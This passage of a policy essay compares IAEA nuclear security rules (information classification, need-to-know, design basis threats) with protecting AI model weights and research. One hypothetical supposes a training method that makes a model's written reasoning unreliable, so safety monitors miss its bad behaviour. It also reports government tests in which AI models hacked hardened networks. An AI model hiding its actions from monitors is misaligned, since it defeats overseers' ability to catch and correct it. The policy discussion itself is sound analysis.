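There is also no obvious limit on what to classify. Almost any fact about a plant could be useful in combination with others, and a regulator that classified them all could publish very little. The IAEA leaves that limit to judgement and guidance. A reasonable approach would be to protect the fact that is hardest to find elsewhere, such as the exact position of each sensor, and accept that the others are public.

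### Marking too much or too little

If an organisation gives information too low a label, an attacker may find it easier to obtain. Labels that are too high cost money and can conflict with policies on openness. The IAEA warned in 2015 that overly high labels also make the labels less meaningful to users. If nearly every document is marked Secret, staff cannot tell from the label which ones need the most care.

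Officials have good reasons to choose the higher label. They can lower it later, but raising it may achieve nothing once many people have copies. The IAEA wants states to punish unauthorised disclosure but proposes no penalty for overclassifying a document, so an official who chooses too high a label takes little personal risk.

One remedy is regular review. The draft calls for a review of each label after a default period, or sooner if the threat, the technology or the facility's status changes. Organisations should record their reasons for changing a label. In some countries, freedom of information laws provide an outside check, because a classification mark does not automatically exempt a document from release.

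How long information stays sensitive varies greatly. The route of a shipment may be sensitive for only a few hours, and the normal procedures may be too slow for the people who need it. For such cases the draft allows measures as simple as code words, if staff have agreed on them in advance and protect their meaning. The layout of a strong room may be sensitive for decades. An organisation that relies on encryption to protect such a file should ask experts whether the encryption will resist attack for that long, perhaps even by future quantum computers.

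### Need to know and need to hold

Under the *need-to-know* rule, people, processes and computer systems get only the information their work requires, so even a trustworthy employee should not see everything with a given label. Organisations should keep lists of who has access and withdraw that access when the need ends.

The rule can cause accidents if it is applied too strictly. If engineers don't know about a security feature, they may design something that interferes with it. Information about an attack in progress is also sensitive, but sharing it quickly with other sites may prevent more harm than a leak would cause. The draft says organisations should weigh these risks instead of always choosing secrecy.

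The 2015 guide also includes a *need-to-hold* rule, under which people may physically keep only the information they need for their work. For example, a manager might need to read a vulnerability report but not to keep a copy at home. The draft pairs need-to-know with a broader principle, *least privilege*, under which people and machines get only the authority and capabilities their tasks require.

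Need-to-hold may be the more useful idea for model weights. RAND's SL3 benchmarks include software that applies much the same rule, letting staff use the weights without copying them. The rule works less well for research secrets that staff already know.

### Sending information across borders

Nuclear operators buy equipment and services abroad, so some sensitive information has to leave the country. Suppose a plant orders an alarm system from a foreign company, and the company needs drawings that the plant's government has marked Confidential. Before the plant shares the drawings, the two governments should have an agreement requiring the company to protect them consistently with the requirements of the plant's country.

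Such agreements usually describe how each state must protect information at each classification level. They should also deal with conflicts between the two countries' laws. For example, if the company's government receives a copy of the drawings, someone might request them under that country's freedom of information law.

If there is no agreement between governments, the plant has to rely more on its contract with the company. The contract can require the company to run an information security system, name a person responsible for it and allow inspections of its premises. The plant's government could also insist that the company keep a local office, which would be subject to local law. A contract alone is weaker than an agreement, since the plant could sue the company for a leak but the plant's government might struggle to punish an employee abroad.

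An AI developer that rents data centres in several countries would have the same difficulty with building plans, access lists and security logs. It could write protections into its leases, but it would need governments to agree on what happens when a court or agency in one country demands information about a site in another.

### Secrets about security and secrets about weapons

The IAEA's guide explains how to protect information about how states and operators secure nuclear material and facilities. It does not cover the secrecy of weapon designs, which falls under other national laws. The draft covers only civil uses and leaves out information that states classify for other purposes.

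The two subjects overlap slightly. The 2015 guide's advice on classification mentions "design information useful in developing a device" and the location of a nuclear weapon. The 2025 draft drops both phrases but still tells officials to consider whether information could help someone make an improvised nuclear device. The draft also lists new reactor designs as potentially confidential, because they could show an attacker how to compromise a plant.

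AI needs the same distinction. A diagram of a data centre's network could help a thief reach the weights, so it resembles the information that the guide protects. A new training method could help a rival build a model, so it is more like a weapon design. The draft also excludes information that matters only to an organisation's operations or finances, and companies would describe many of their research secrets in those terms. Weights are information too, but in this comparison they correspond to the plutonium, because they are what the thief wants.

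An AI version of Annex II would be fairly easy to start. A developer could disclose that it limits outgoing data, that outside experts have tested its defences, and which security level it is aiming for. It would keep secret the amount of data that triggers an alert, the flaws it has not yet fixed, and the names of people who can access the weights.

Under California's SB 53, each company initially decides which security details to omit from its published framework. In nuclear security, a government authority sets the criteria for withholding information and operators apply them. A public list of what developers should normally disclose would make it easier to challenge a company that withheld something harmless.

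## Which AI research could be kept secret

A developer might want to keep its defences secret, along with training methods that make its models cheaper or stronger, findings about the harm its models could do, and research on making them safe. The reasons for secrecy differ for each of these, though people often call them all "sensitive AI research".

| Kind of information | Whom disclosure could harm | How long it might stay secret | What secrecy costs |
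|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the developer's own security | The developer, and victims of anyone who steals a model | Until the developer changes its defences | Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the defences work |
| Training methods | The developer, and its country if a rival state catches up | Probably months, because rivals work on the same problems | Other researchers repeat the work, and the public cannot see how fast AI is advancing |
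| Findings about dangerous capabilities | Victims of anyone who copies the method | Until someone else tests a similar model | Possible victims get no warning |
| Safety research | Usually nobody, unless it shows how to get round a safeguard | About as long as a training method | Other developers may release models with a fault that someone has already found |

The case for secrecy is strongest for security details. Other scientists do not need to know how much outgoing data sets off an alarm at one company's data centre, and they could not discover it through their own research.

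Rivals can discover training methods independently. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its training method in detail. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that produced a model of similar ability, and OpenAI's chief research officer said DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. OpenAI had presumably known its method for a while before the release, so the secret lasted longer than four months. The release itself showed rivals that the approach worked, which may have saved them a lot of time.

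A developer can sometimes warn about a dangerous capability without publishing the method. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new American standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. It is unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, but if two teams could make such discoveries within months, a third probably could too.

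Safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as safety work. Companies later used it to turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. The method was important both as safety work and as a training method, so a rule that exempted safety research from secrecy would have released it, and a rule that covered all training methods would have hidden it.

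### Restricted Data

American law can already make private research secret, but only nuclear research. *Rethinking “Formerly Restricted Data”* (Aftergood, 2010) explains that officials classify most national security information under an executive order. Someone has to decide to classify it, and the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

Nuclear weapons information comes under the Atomic Energy Act instead. Congress passed the first version in 1946 to continue the strict secrecy of the wartime bomb project. The current Act, from 1954, defines *Restricted Data* as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified.

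Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, a rule that lawyers call "born secret". Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule covers an undergraduate's independent discovery as well as work in a government laboratory. Anyone who communicates such data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone about to disclose it.

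The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that if the public could extract nuclear weapons information from a model's published weights, the weights might be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they are created. If a company kept the weights private and filtered the model's answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. But an ordinary training method is not nuclear data, so Congress would need to pass a new law to make it born secret.

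### The *Progressive* case

The government tried to enforce the born-secret rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and worked out how a hydrogen bomb works, without using classified documents. When *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article, the government sued. It accepted that the underlying information was public, but argued that Morland had put certain concepts together for the first time.

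Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He doubted the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought wrongly allowing publication could do far more harm than wrongly delaying it.

The injunction did not stop other people from working on the same problem. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in bomb design, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeal court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

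The case showed that an American court might block private research for a few months when the feared harm was nuclear. It also showed that a lawsuit can damage the secret it is meant to protect. By suing, the government in effect confirmed that Morland was broadly right and drew attention to the question.

The leak did less harm than it might have because building a hydrogen bomb also takes rare material and very difficult engineering. A rival with plenty of chips, however, could soon use a leaked AI training method.

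### Secrecy orders and export rules

Two other American laws can restrict private research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, asked the office to impose a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. The office did so, but lifted the order within months after protests.

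An AI developer can avoid this law by not applying for a patent. Companies that keep their training methods as trade secrets have little reason to apply anyway.

Export rules cover technical data as well as goods. A company may need a licence to send controlled designs abroad, or to show them to a foreign employee in the United States. The rules generally exempt published research, so they are mainly useful against private transfers.

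In the 1990s the government used export rules to restrict publication too. The rules required a licence for Snuffle, an encryption program Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project. He complained that he was not free to teach the algorithm, present it at conferences or publish it (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). In 1996 a district court accepted that his software was a form of speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

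Mark and Scher think the American constitution's protection of free speech probably covers AI algorithms but not model weights. They expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a "classic prior restraint", an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Working instructions for a dangerous virus might meet that test, but a paper on making training 30 per cent cheaper probably would not.

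### What developers withhold

Leading American developers already keep many training methods secret for commercial reasons. The Foundation for American Innovation lists proprietary algorithms, model weights and training data among the valuable assets in a training data centre. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying the publication of strategic papers on generative AI by six months. DeepSeek published much more about its methods that year.

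Developers publish more about capabilities and safety, usually in reports released with new models. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in these reports.

The clearest case of government pressure concerns encryption. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the version in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and Google had all but stopped in November. The NSA was considering three further measures:

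- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI;
- a first look for the agency at any significant code-breaking discovery.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) described a directive that would also cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research, and noted that the NSA's legal authority was unclear. The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was protecting the companies from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency did not specify in that reply what it had asked the companies to do.

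The NSA's role may extend beyond encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October the administration had not published its framework for releasing AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Unlike most nuclear security rules, these rules are secret, which makes them much harder for outsiders to challenge.

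### The argument over classifying AI research

Mark and Scher cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for giving agencies power to classify AI research, including research by private companies. Researchers could publish their work once the government declassified it. Mark and Scher call this a sound policy but do not argue that it should take priority over others.

Their best historical evidence comes from before the Act. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues began withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publishing the American result might have corrected their mistake. Although the basic science was already public, secrecy about one measurement may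 have mattered a great deal.

Secrecy can also give defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new encryption standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Other organisations can use this time too, but only because the companies and the government said publicly that the old encryption was weaker than people had thought. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

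Foreign researchers will keep working while American ones pause. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause could have used up about two thirds of the American lead in this field. Another source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if officials classified it.

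The NSA would also have a conflict of interest if it decided which research to keep secret. It breaks codes as well as helping to protect them, so it can benefit from a weakness that everyone else needs to fix. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives two examples of why outsiders distrust government control of this field. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would hold, and an outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it. Later the NSA secretly influenced an official standard for generating encryption keys, which the standards agency withdrew after the Snowden leaks of 2013.

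The worry that secrecy hides misconduct has a nuclear precedent. In 1947 an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about experiments on humans if releasing them might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The current executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly challenge the classification of a document they have never seen.

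An AI developer could use a secrecy rule to hide skipped tests or weak safety research. Classification would also increase the risk to employees who wanted to warn the public. Leaking classified information is much more likely to lead to prison than leaking a trade secret, which usually risks dismissal and a lawsuit.

These arguments support a narrow rule at most. A government has good reason to delay publication of a working attack while people fix the systems it would damage. It has a much weaker case for classifying general training methods, which rivals will probably rediscover, and almost no case for hiding whether a developer tested its model and what the developer concluded.

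### Classifying an invented result

Suppose a developer's researchers find that a short extra stage of training, costing 1 per cent as much as the original run, makes models much better at long tasks, including breaking into computer networks. They also find that after this stage the models' written reasoning is a poor guide to their actions, so safety monitors that read the reasoning miss more bad behaviour. This result is at once a training method, a finding about a dangerous capability and a piece of safety research.

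The IAEA's draft guide helps at first. The researchers could put the training recipe, the hacking scores and the warning about monitors in three separate documents, each with its own label. They would then consider what an adversary could do with each document. A criminal could use the recipe to turn an openly available model into a better hacking tool, so the recipe might be labelled Secret. The detailed scores might be Restricted, and the warning might need no label.

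But the warning is not much use to other developers unless it describes the kind of training that causes the problem, and a clear description would help anyone trying to reproduce it. The need-to-know rule doesn't resolve this well, because the people who need the information include rival companies and independent scientists. At a nuclear plant, the people who need a secret mostly work for the operator, the regulator or the response force.

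The classifier would also struggle to estimate the harm, which depends on how soon others will find the method. If ten rival teams each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding it in any month, the chance that none would find it within six months would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 per cent. With only one such team, that chance would be about 74 per cent. The developer cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, because its rivals keep their discoveries secret too.

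The draft's classification steps also leave out the value of publishing. This matters little for a guard rota, which has no scientific value, but it matters here because other developers might be relying on monitors that no longer work. An AI version would need an extra step to identify who could use the information to prevent harm and how soon they need it. The developer might give the full result to a government body and to other developers that use such monitors, publish the warning within weeks without the recipe, and review the recipe's label every three months. It should not make those decisions alone, because it would profit from hiding the recipe and the warning might embarrass it.

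## Public rules and a secret description of the threat

The designers of a nuclear site's defences need to know what kind of attack to expect, but a thief who had the same information could plan a stronger one. If the guards have prepared for eight people with rifles and hand tools, a ninth person or a bag of explosives might be enough to beat them. Governments therefore publish the rules that apply to every site but restrict access to the documents that describe the expected attackers and each site's defences.

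| Document | What it contains | Who normally reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The recommendations in INFCIRC/225 and the national regulations that draw on them | Anyone |
| Threat assessment | What the state knows about possible attackers, and how far it trusts each source | Intelligence services, police, the regulator and other authorities involved |
| Design basis threat | The attackers that operators must be able to defeat | The regulator, and operators' staff who need it for their work |
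| Site security plan | How one site would defeat them | The operator and the regulator |

The method for writing the secret documents is public. Anyone can download the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (No. 10-G), revised in 2021. Its model design basis threat is a blank table, with "Insert a number" where the size of the attacking group would go.

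### Deriving the design basis threat

The state starts with the threat assessment. Its authorities collect information from intelligence services, police, customs, the armed forces, operators and public sources, and judge how credible each item is. The IAEA lists 20 attributes to consider for each possible attacker, including weapons, funding, computer skills, local sympathisers and willingness to die. The authorities should also consider credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated.

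A competent authority then derives the design basis threat in five tasks. In a country with a research reactor that uses highly enriched uranium, the threat assessment might describe six armed separatists with explosives, a smuggling ring that bribes officials but avoids violence, hackers who once disabled a factory's alarms, and protesters who climb fences.

The authority first screens out attackers who could not do unacceptable harm. It drops the protesters, who have no means of opening a strong room, and records its reasons so that it can reconsider if they acquire the means. It may also drop a capable group that seems to have neither motive nor intention, but the IAEA advises caution in doing so. Nothing suggests that the smugglers want uranium, but the intelligence on them is limited, so the authority does not drop them.

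Next, it sorts the remaining groups into a few types, in this example armed and unarmed, and gives each type a realistic set of attributes. The IAEA warns against simply combining the most extreme features of every group. The separatists could plausibly hire the hackers, so the armed type can disable alarms. The separatists have no known link to the smugglers' contacts in the customs service, so only the unarmed type has those contacts.

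The authority then adjusts the result for policy. It usually assumes greater capabilities if the evidence is in doubt, and may assume lesser ones to limit cost. For example, it might raise the number of armed attackers from six to eight because the police have undercounted the separatists before. It might then drop the attackers' heaviest weapon from the description because defending against it would cost far more than the country spends on protecting chemical plants that could do as much harm. The authority can also take into account the confidence of neighbouring countries.

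The fourth task is to tailor the description to particular sites and activities. For example, attackers may reach a riverside reactor by boat, while a lorry carrying fresh fuel needs a different description. Finally, other authorities and affected parties comment, and the lead authority decides on the text.

The policy adjustment is the hardest task for outsiders to judge. After the adjustment, the threat description reflects both what the state knows about attackers and what it is willing to pay for, and a reader of the finished document may not be able to tell the two apart.

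### Why existing defences do not count

The IAEA tells authorities to ignore existing defences when they judge what an attacker could do. An authority should therefore keep the smugglers in its description of the threat, even if the operator argues that the reactor's new strong room would stop them.

The argument is circular. If the authority dropped the smugglers because of the strong room, the design basis threat would contain no attacker who made the strong room necessary. The operator could later replace the room with something cheaper and still comply, and the smugglers could then get in. The IAEA calls its rule "deliberately conservative".

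A developer could easily make the same mistake with model weights. It might leave dishonest engineers out of its threat description because its software prevents them from copying the weights. A year later, another team might remove that software to speed up research, without realising that the threat description depended on it.

### Performance-based and prescriptive rules

Under *performance-based* rules, the regulator shows operators the design basis threat and each operator designs defences to defeat it. Under *prescriptive* rules, the regulator works out which measures are necessary and orders operators to install them, without showing them the design basis threat.

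In the earlier example, the theft takes 14 minutes and the guards reach the thieves ten minutes after the first alarm, with four minutes to spare. If a new design basis threat gave the thieves explosives that cut the time to break into the strong room from six minutes to one, the theft would take nine minutes and the guards would arrive a minute late. Under performance-based rules, the operator could strengthen the door, add another barrier or station the guards closer, and the regulator would check whether the new plan works. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator would do a similar calculation for a typical site and might order every operator to fit a stronger door, including those whose guards were already close enough.

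The IAEA notes that performance-based rules make spending more efficient and can give greater assurance, but require more skill and resources from both regulator and operator. They also mean that more people know the secret description of the threat. Prescriptive rules keep that description within government, but operators who don't know what a measure is for are less likely to notice when attackers have found a way round it.

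A regulator can safely publish a rule that requires only that an operator defeat the design basis threat. But an attacker can learn something about the defences from a published list of required measures, so a regulator that prescribes measures has more reason to keep some of its rules secret.

Many states may prefer a mixture. The IAEA wants states to consider a design basis threat for theft of Category I material and for sabotage with high radiological consequences. For less dangerous material, the regulator can prescribe measures using a simpler *representative threat statement*, which is not specific to one site.

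### The American rules

The United States publishes an outline of its design basis threats in section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Operators must use these threats to design systems against sabotage and theft, according to *Purpose and scope*, the eCFR's unofficial but continuously updated text of that section. The NRC calls the threats a "general description" of the attackers and says they have been in its regulations since 1979.

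The public outline describes attackers who are well trained and willing to kill or be killed. They may have inside help, automatic weapons and explosives, and they can split into several groups. Operators must also prepare for vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The outline omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs.

The NRC puts such details in separate, unpublished guidance. The guidance on theft is classified, and the guidance on sabotage is *Safeguards Information*, a category for sensitive but unclassified details of nuclear security. People need a work-related reason and a background check to read it, but not necessarily a full security clearance, so the NRC can share it with private companies fairly easily.

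Restricted documents also let the regulator act before it finishes changing its public rules. On 29 April 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, the NRC imposed new design basis threats on operators by order. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, a final rule published almost four years later in March 2007, put similar requirements into the general regulations.

Mock attacks test whether a site's defences would work. A 2005 law requires the NRC to hold them at least once every three years at power reactors and certain other sites, and to make them resemble the design basis threat as closely as practicable. A trained team plays the attackers, using weapons that fire harmless signals, and tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. The NRC reports the results to Congress each year and publishes a version without the sensitive details, so the public can learn that some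 sites did badly but not how to repeat the attack.

### Guidance that the IAEA restricted

The IAEA has not always published its own guidance. Its catalogue marks the *Handbook on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2002), also called TECDOC-1276, as "Restricted". It is unclear whether operators as well as governments could obtain it. Anyone can download the 54-page *Guidance and Considerations for the Implementation of INFCIRC/225/Rev.4* (2000).

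The restriction on the handbook's contents did not last. The IAEA's *Handbook on the design of physical protection systems for nuclear material* (2021) says that it updates a handbook "issued with restricted distribution", which a footnote identifies as TECDOC-1276. The new handbook, No. 40-T in the Nuclear Security Series, is public. It is about as long as the 186-page original, and more than 60 of its pages cover detecting intruders. The IAEA may still have left out the most sensitive passages, but only someone with both versions could check.

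So the term "confidential standards" accurately described at least one IAEA document for nearly two decades. The agency later published similar guidance, which suggests it came to think that publication would help operators and regulators more than it would help attackers.

### Whether a public baseline helps attackers

A published minimum gives attackers some information. For example, American regulations have long required at least ten armed responders at a nuclear power plant. Someone planning a raid can read this and rule out a group of three. The number is most useful to an attacker when a site has only the required minimum, which is quite likely if guards are expensive.

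But the attacker still doesn't know how many guards are on duty that night, where they are or what weapons they have. The 2021 handbook suggests that keeping such details confidential may deter attackers by denying them information they need. Most of the protection therefore comes from secrecy about the site, which a published baseline need not weaken.

A baseline would also be hard to keep secret for long, because every operator, equipment supplier and trading partner would need a copy. A leak would affect all the sites that relied on it. In encryption, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Similarly, a security baseline that fails as soon as an attacker reads it was probably already too weak.

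The nuclear record can't settle whether publishing security rules helps thieves. I know of no theft that investigators have blamed on INFCIRC/225, but thieves rarely reveal what they read, and governments may keep the details of a theft secret. The handbook similarly warns operators not to treat the absence of attacks as proof that their defences have deterred anyone.

Publishing a baseline for AI seems to carry little risk. The draft SL5 standard is already public, and a baseline could let each site set sensitive figures, such as the amount of outgoing data that triggers an alarm.

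### Whether secrecy hides weak rules

The worry about weak rules is better supported. Before the 2007 rule, the public American description of the threat referred to an attack by "several persons". Critics said this meant three in practice. Citizens could not check that by reading the regulation, because its wording could have meant three attackers or twelve.

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised its description of the threat after 2001. It found the process generally logical, but reported that NRC staff had changed some parts of a draft after the nuclear industry commented on it. The GAO warned that this made the changes appear to reflect what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, instead of what terrorists could do.

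The IAEA wants operators to comment on cost, so consulting the industry was not wrong in itself, but the consultation could change the description of the attackers without the public seeing the change. It would be better to finish assessing what attackers can do before operators comment, and then to record separately any reduction made because of cost.

A regulator can also keep its guidance secret, as well as its description of the threat. The full text of the NRC's June 2026 guidance for research reactors is available only to those who need to know it, such as companies that hold a licence or intend to apply for one. The public cannot read all of it, even though the NRC describes it in its notice as a "rule" under the law that lets Congress review agencies' rules.

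A country that wants to keep its design basis threat secret should give an independent body the kind of access the GAO had for its review. The GAO's auditors could read the secret documents and publish their criticisms without repeating the details. The country should also publish an outline of the threat that is specific enough for the public to complain if it leaves out an obvious danger, such as an attack through a supplier.

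### Who would write the description for AI

The European Union's code of practice lets AI developers choose the attackers they defend against. They can start from RAND's public classes of attacker, but a company that chooses its own class also chooses roughly how much it will have to spend. A government could instead choose for all of them, using intelligence that no company has.

Britain already has two bodies that could do much of the work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) studies attackers, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what AI models can do. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* is a public assessment of AI-enabled threats up to 2028. Allied governments can also issue such warnings together. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes a June alert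 in which the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said they expected AI to transform cyber attack and defence within months.

A design basis threat would have to be more specific than these warnings. It might state how many undisclosed software flaws the attackers can exploit, how much computing power they can use, whether they can bribe an engineer, and how long they are prepared to wait. The IAEA's blank table has rows for hacking skills and tools, but its guide describes a cyber attack alone as very unlikely to be enough to steal nuclear material. A cyber attack alone can easily be enough to steal model weights, so these rows would need much more detail for AI.

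The intelligence agencies that would write the threat description also break into networks themselves, and they may not want to describe a method they still use, even to a company that needs to defend against it. Developers should therefore contribute what they learn from attacks on their own systems, and an auditor with access to secrets should ask what the agencies left out.

Within a company, perhaps a few dozen people would need the full description of the threat: the head of security, the designers of the secure network, the team that runs mock attacks, and an executive who can approve the budget. Other engineers could work from requirements derived from it. For example, an engineer building a limit on outgoing data needs to know the limit, but not which country's hackers it is meant to stop.

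Many AI engineers are foreign nationals who could not easily get a security clearance, so a category like Safeguards Information would suit developers better than full classification. Smaller developers with nobody to receive the secret threat description could follow prescriptive rules instead.

A developer may keep identical copies of a model's weights in several countries, whereas a given piece of plutonium is in only one country at a time. If each country writes its own threat description, a thief can target the copy in the country with the least demanding description. The countries would need to agree on a common minimum for that model, even if each added details of its own.

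### How quickly the description would expire

The IAEA suggests that states might review the threat every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a major change. AI is changing attackers' capabilities faster than that.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests, including Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra typically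 needed about 15 hours and $168 to solve it.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An ordinary company network is also much less isolated than the weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard. Still, a threat description written in April would have been wrong by December if it assumed that only skilled human teams could break into a hardened network.

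AISI has also measured the trend by how long the hacking tasks that AI can complete would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. Over an 18-month review cycle, the tasks AI can complete would become almost five times as long at the slower rate and about 14 times as long at the faster one.

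Not every attacker has the best models with their safeguards off, but AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, authorities can use today's best closed models to roughly forecast what criminals will be able to run themselves in about half a year. The comparison does not show whether open models will match the most recent advances, so the gap could widen again.

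Actual attacks have so far been less novel than the tests might suggest. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A new threat description should therefore still include stolen passwords and unpatched software, and assume that attackers will find them faster.

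Splitting the description into two parts would help. The authority could review the part on attackers' aims, use of insiders and patience once a year, because these change fairly slowly. It could reissue the part on tools and costs every three months, with an expiry date, and again whenever tests showed a jump like the one in December.

Developers could not rebuild a data centre every three months. The IAEA, which faced a milder version of this problem, suggests that states consider designing new sites to withstand stronger attackers than the current assessment describes, because later upgrades can be expensive. It also suggests agreeing in advance on extra measures for periods of higher threat. For example, within a day of a warning, an AI developer could halve the limit on outgoing data, suspend remote access and require a second person to approve any change near the weights.

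## Attackers too strong for the operator

A nuclear plant's guards might stop eight people with rifles, but they could not stop a tank regiment, even if a rule required them to. Under paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28 of the IAEA's guide to threat descriptions, the state chooses a level of attacker capability. The operator has prime responsibility for defending against attackers below that level, and the state takes over above it. The design basis threat should describe only attackers below that level.

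The operator may still have to help against stronger attackers, for example by delaying them or limiting a release of radiation. The two paragraphs do not require the state to show that it could stop the attackers it is responsible for. A government could therefore choose a low level to save operators money, leaving nobody prepared for some attackers.

### What the choice of level costs

Suppose a country has five sites, and keeping one guard on duty day and night takes five employees. If operators must be able to defeat 20 attackers, and this takes 30 guards on duty at each site, they need 750 employees in all. If they only have to defeat eight attackers, and 12 guards per site are enough, they need 300. The state then has to deal with groups of nine to 20. If it keeps 40 troops on duty at a central base, it needs another 200 people, at taxpayers' expense. The total is then 500 people instead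 of 750.

The saving depends on how quickly the troops can arrive. The thieves in the earlier example needed 14 minutes to steal the material, so troops based an hour away could only chase them. Troops might still recover stolen plutonium, but they would be too late to prevent sabotage. The operator could build barriers that delay attackers for an hour, or the state could station extra people at every site, which would use up most of the saving.

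Britain stations armed police at its civil nuclear sites, where private guards generally cannot carry guns. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which the government set up in 2005, also escorts nuclear material in transit, and its officers have police powers up to five kilometres beyond a site's boundary. The operators pay for the service and still have to write and follow their own security plans. A government can therefore provide officers whose powers no company has, while the operator still pays for them and keeps its other security duties.

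### Enemies of the United States

Under American law, what a nuclear operator must defend against depends partly on who the attacker is. Section 50.13 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from September 1967, exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing measures specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). Section 52.10, in the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts*, gives the same exemption to applicants for newer types of licence and for approval of standard designs.

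The rule came out of a dispute over the Turkey Point plant in Florida, a few hundred kilometres from Cuba. Paul Siegel, who opposed the plant's licence, argued that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, should consider the danger of an attack from Cuba. The commission refused. It said that nobody could practicably design a reactor to withstand the full range of modern weapons, and that the armed forces already protected the country. It also said that a licensing hearing on the subject would involve highly sensitive military information and speculation about future wars. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

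Under the commission's last argument, a hearing cannot examine what the armed forces would do, so the public has no way to judge whether anyone is ready for the attackers the operator is allowed to ignore.

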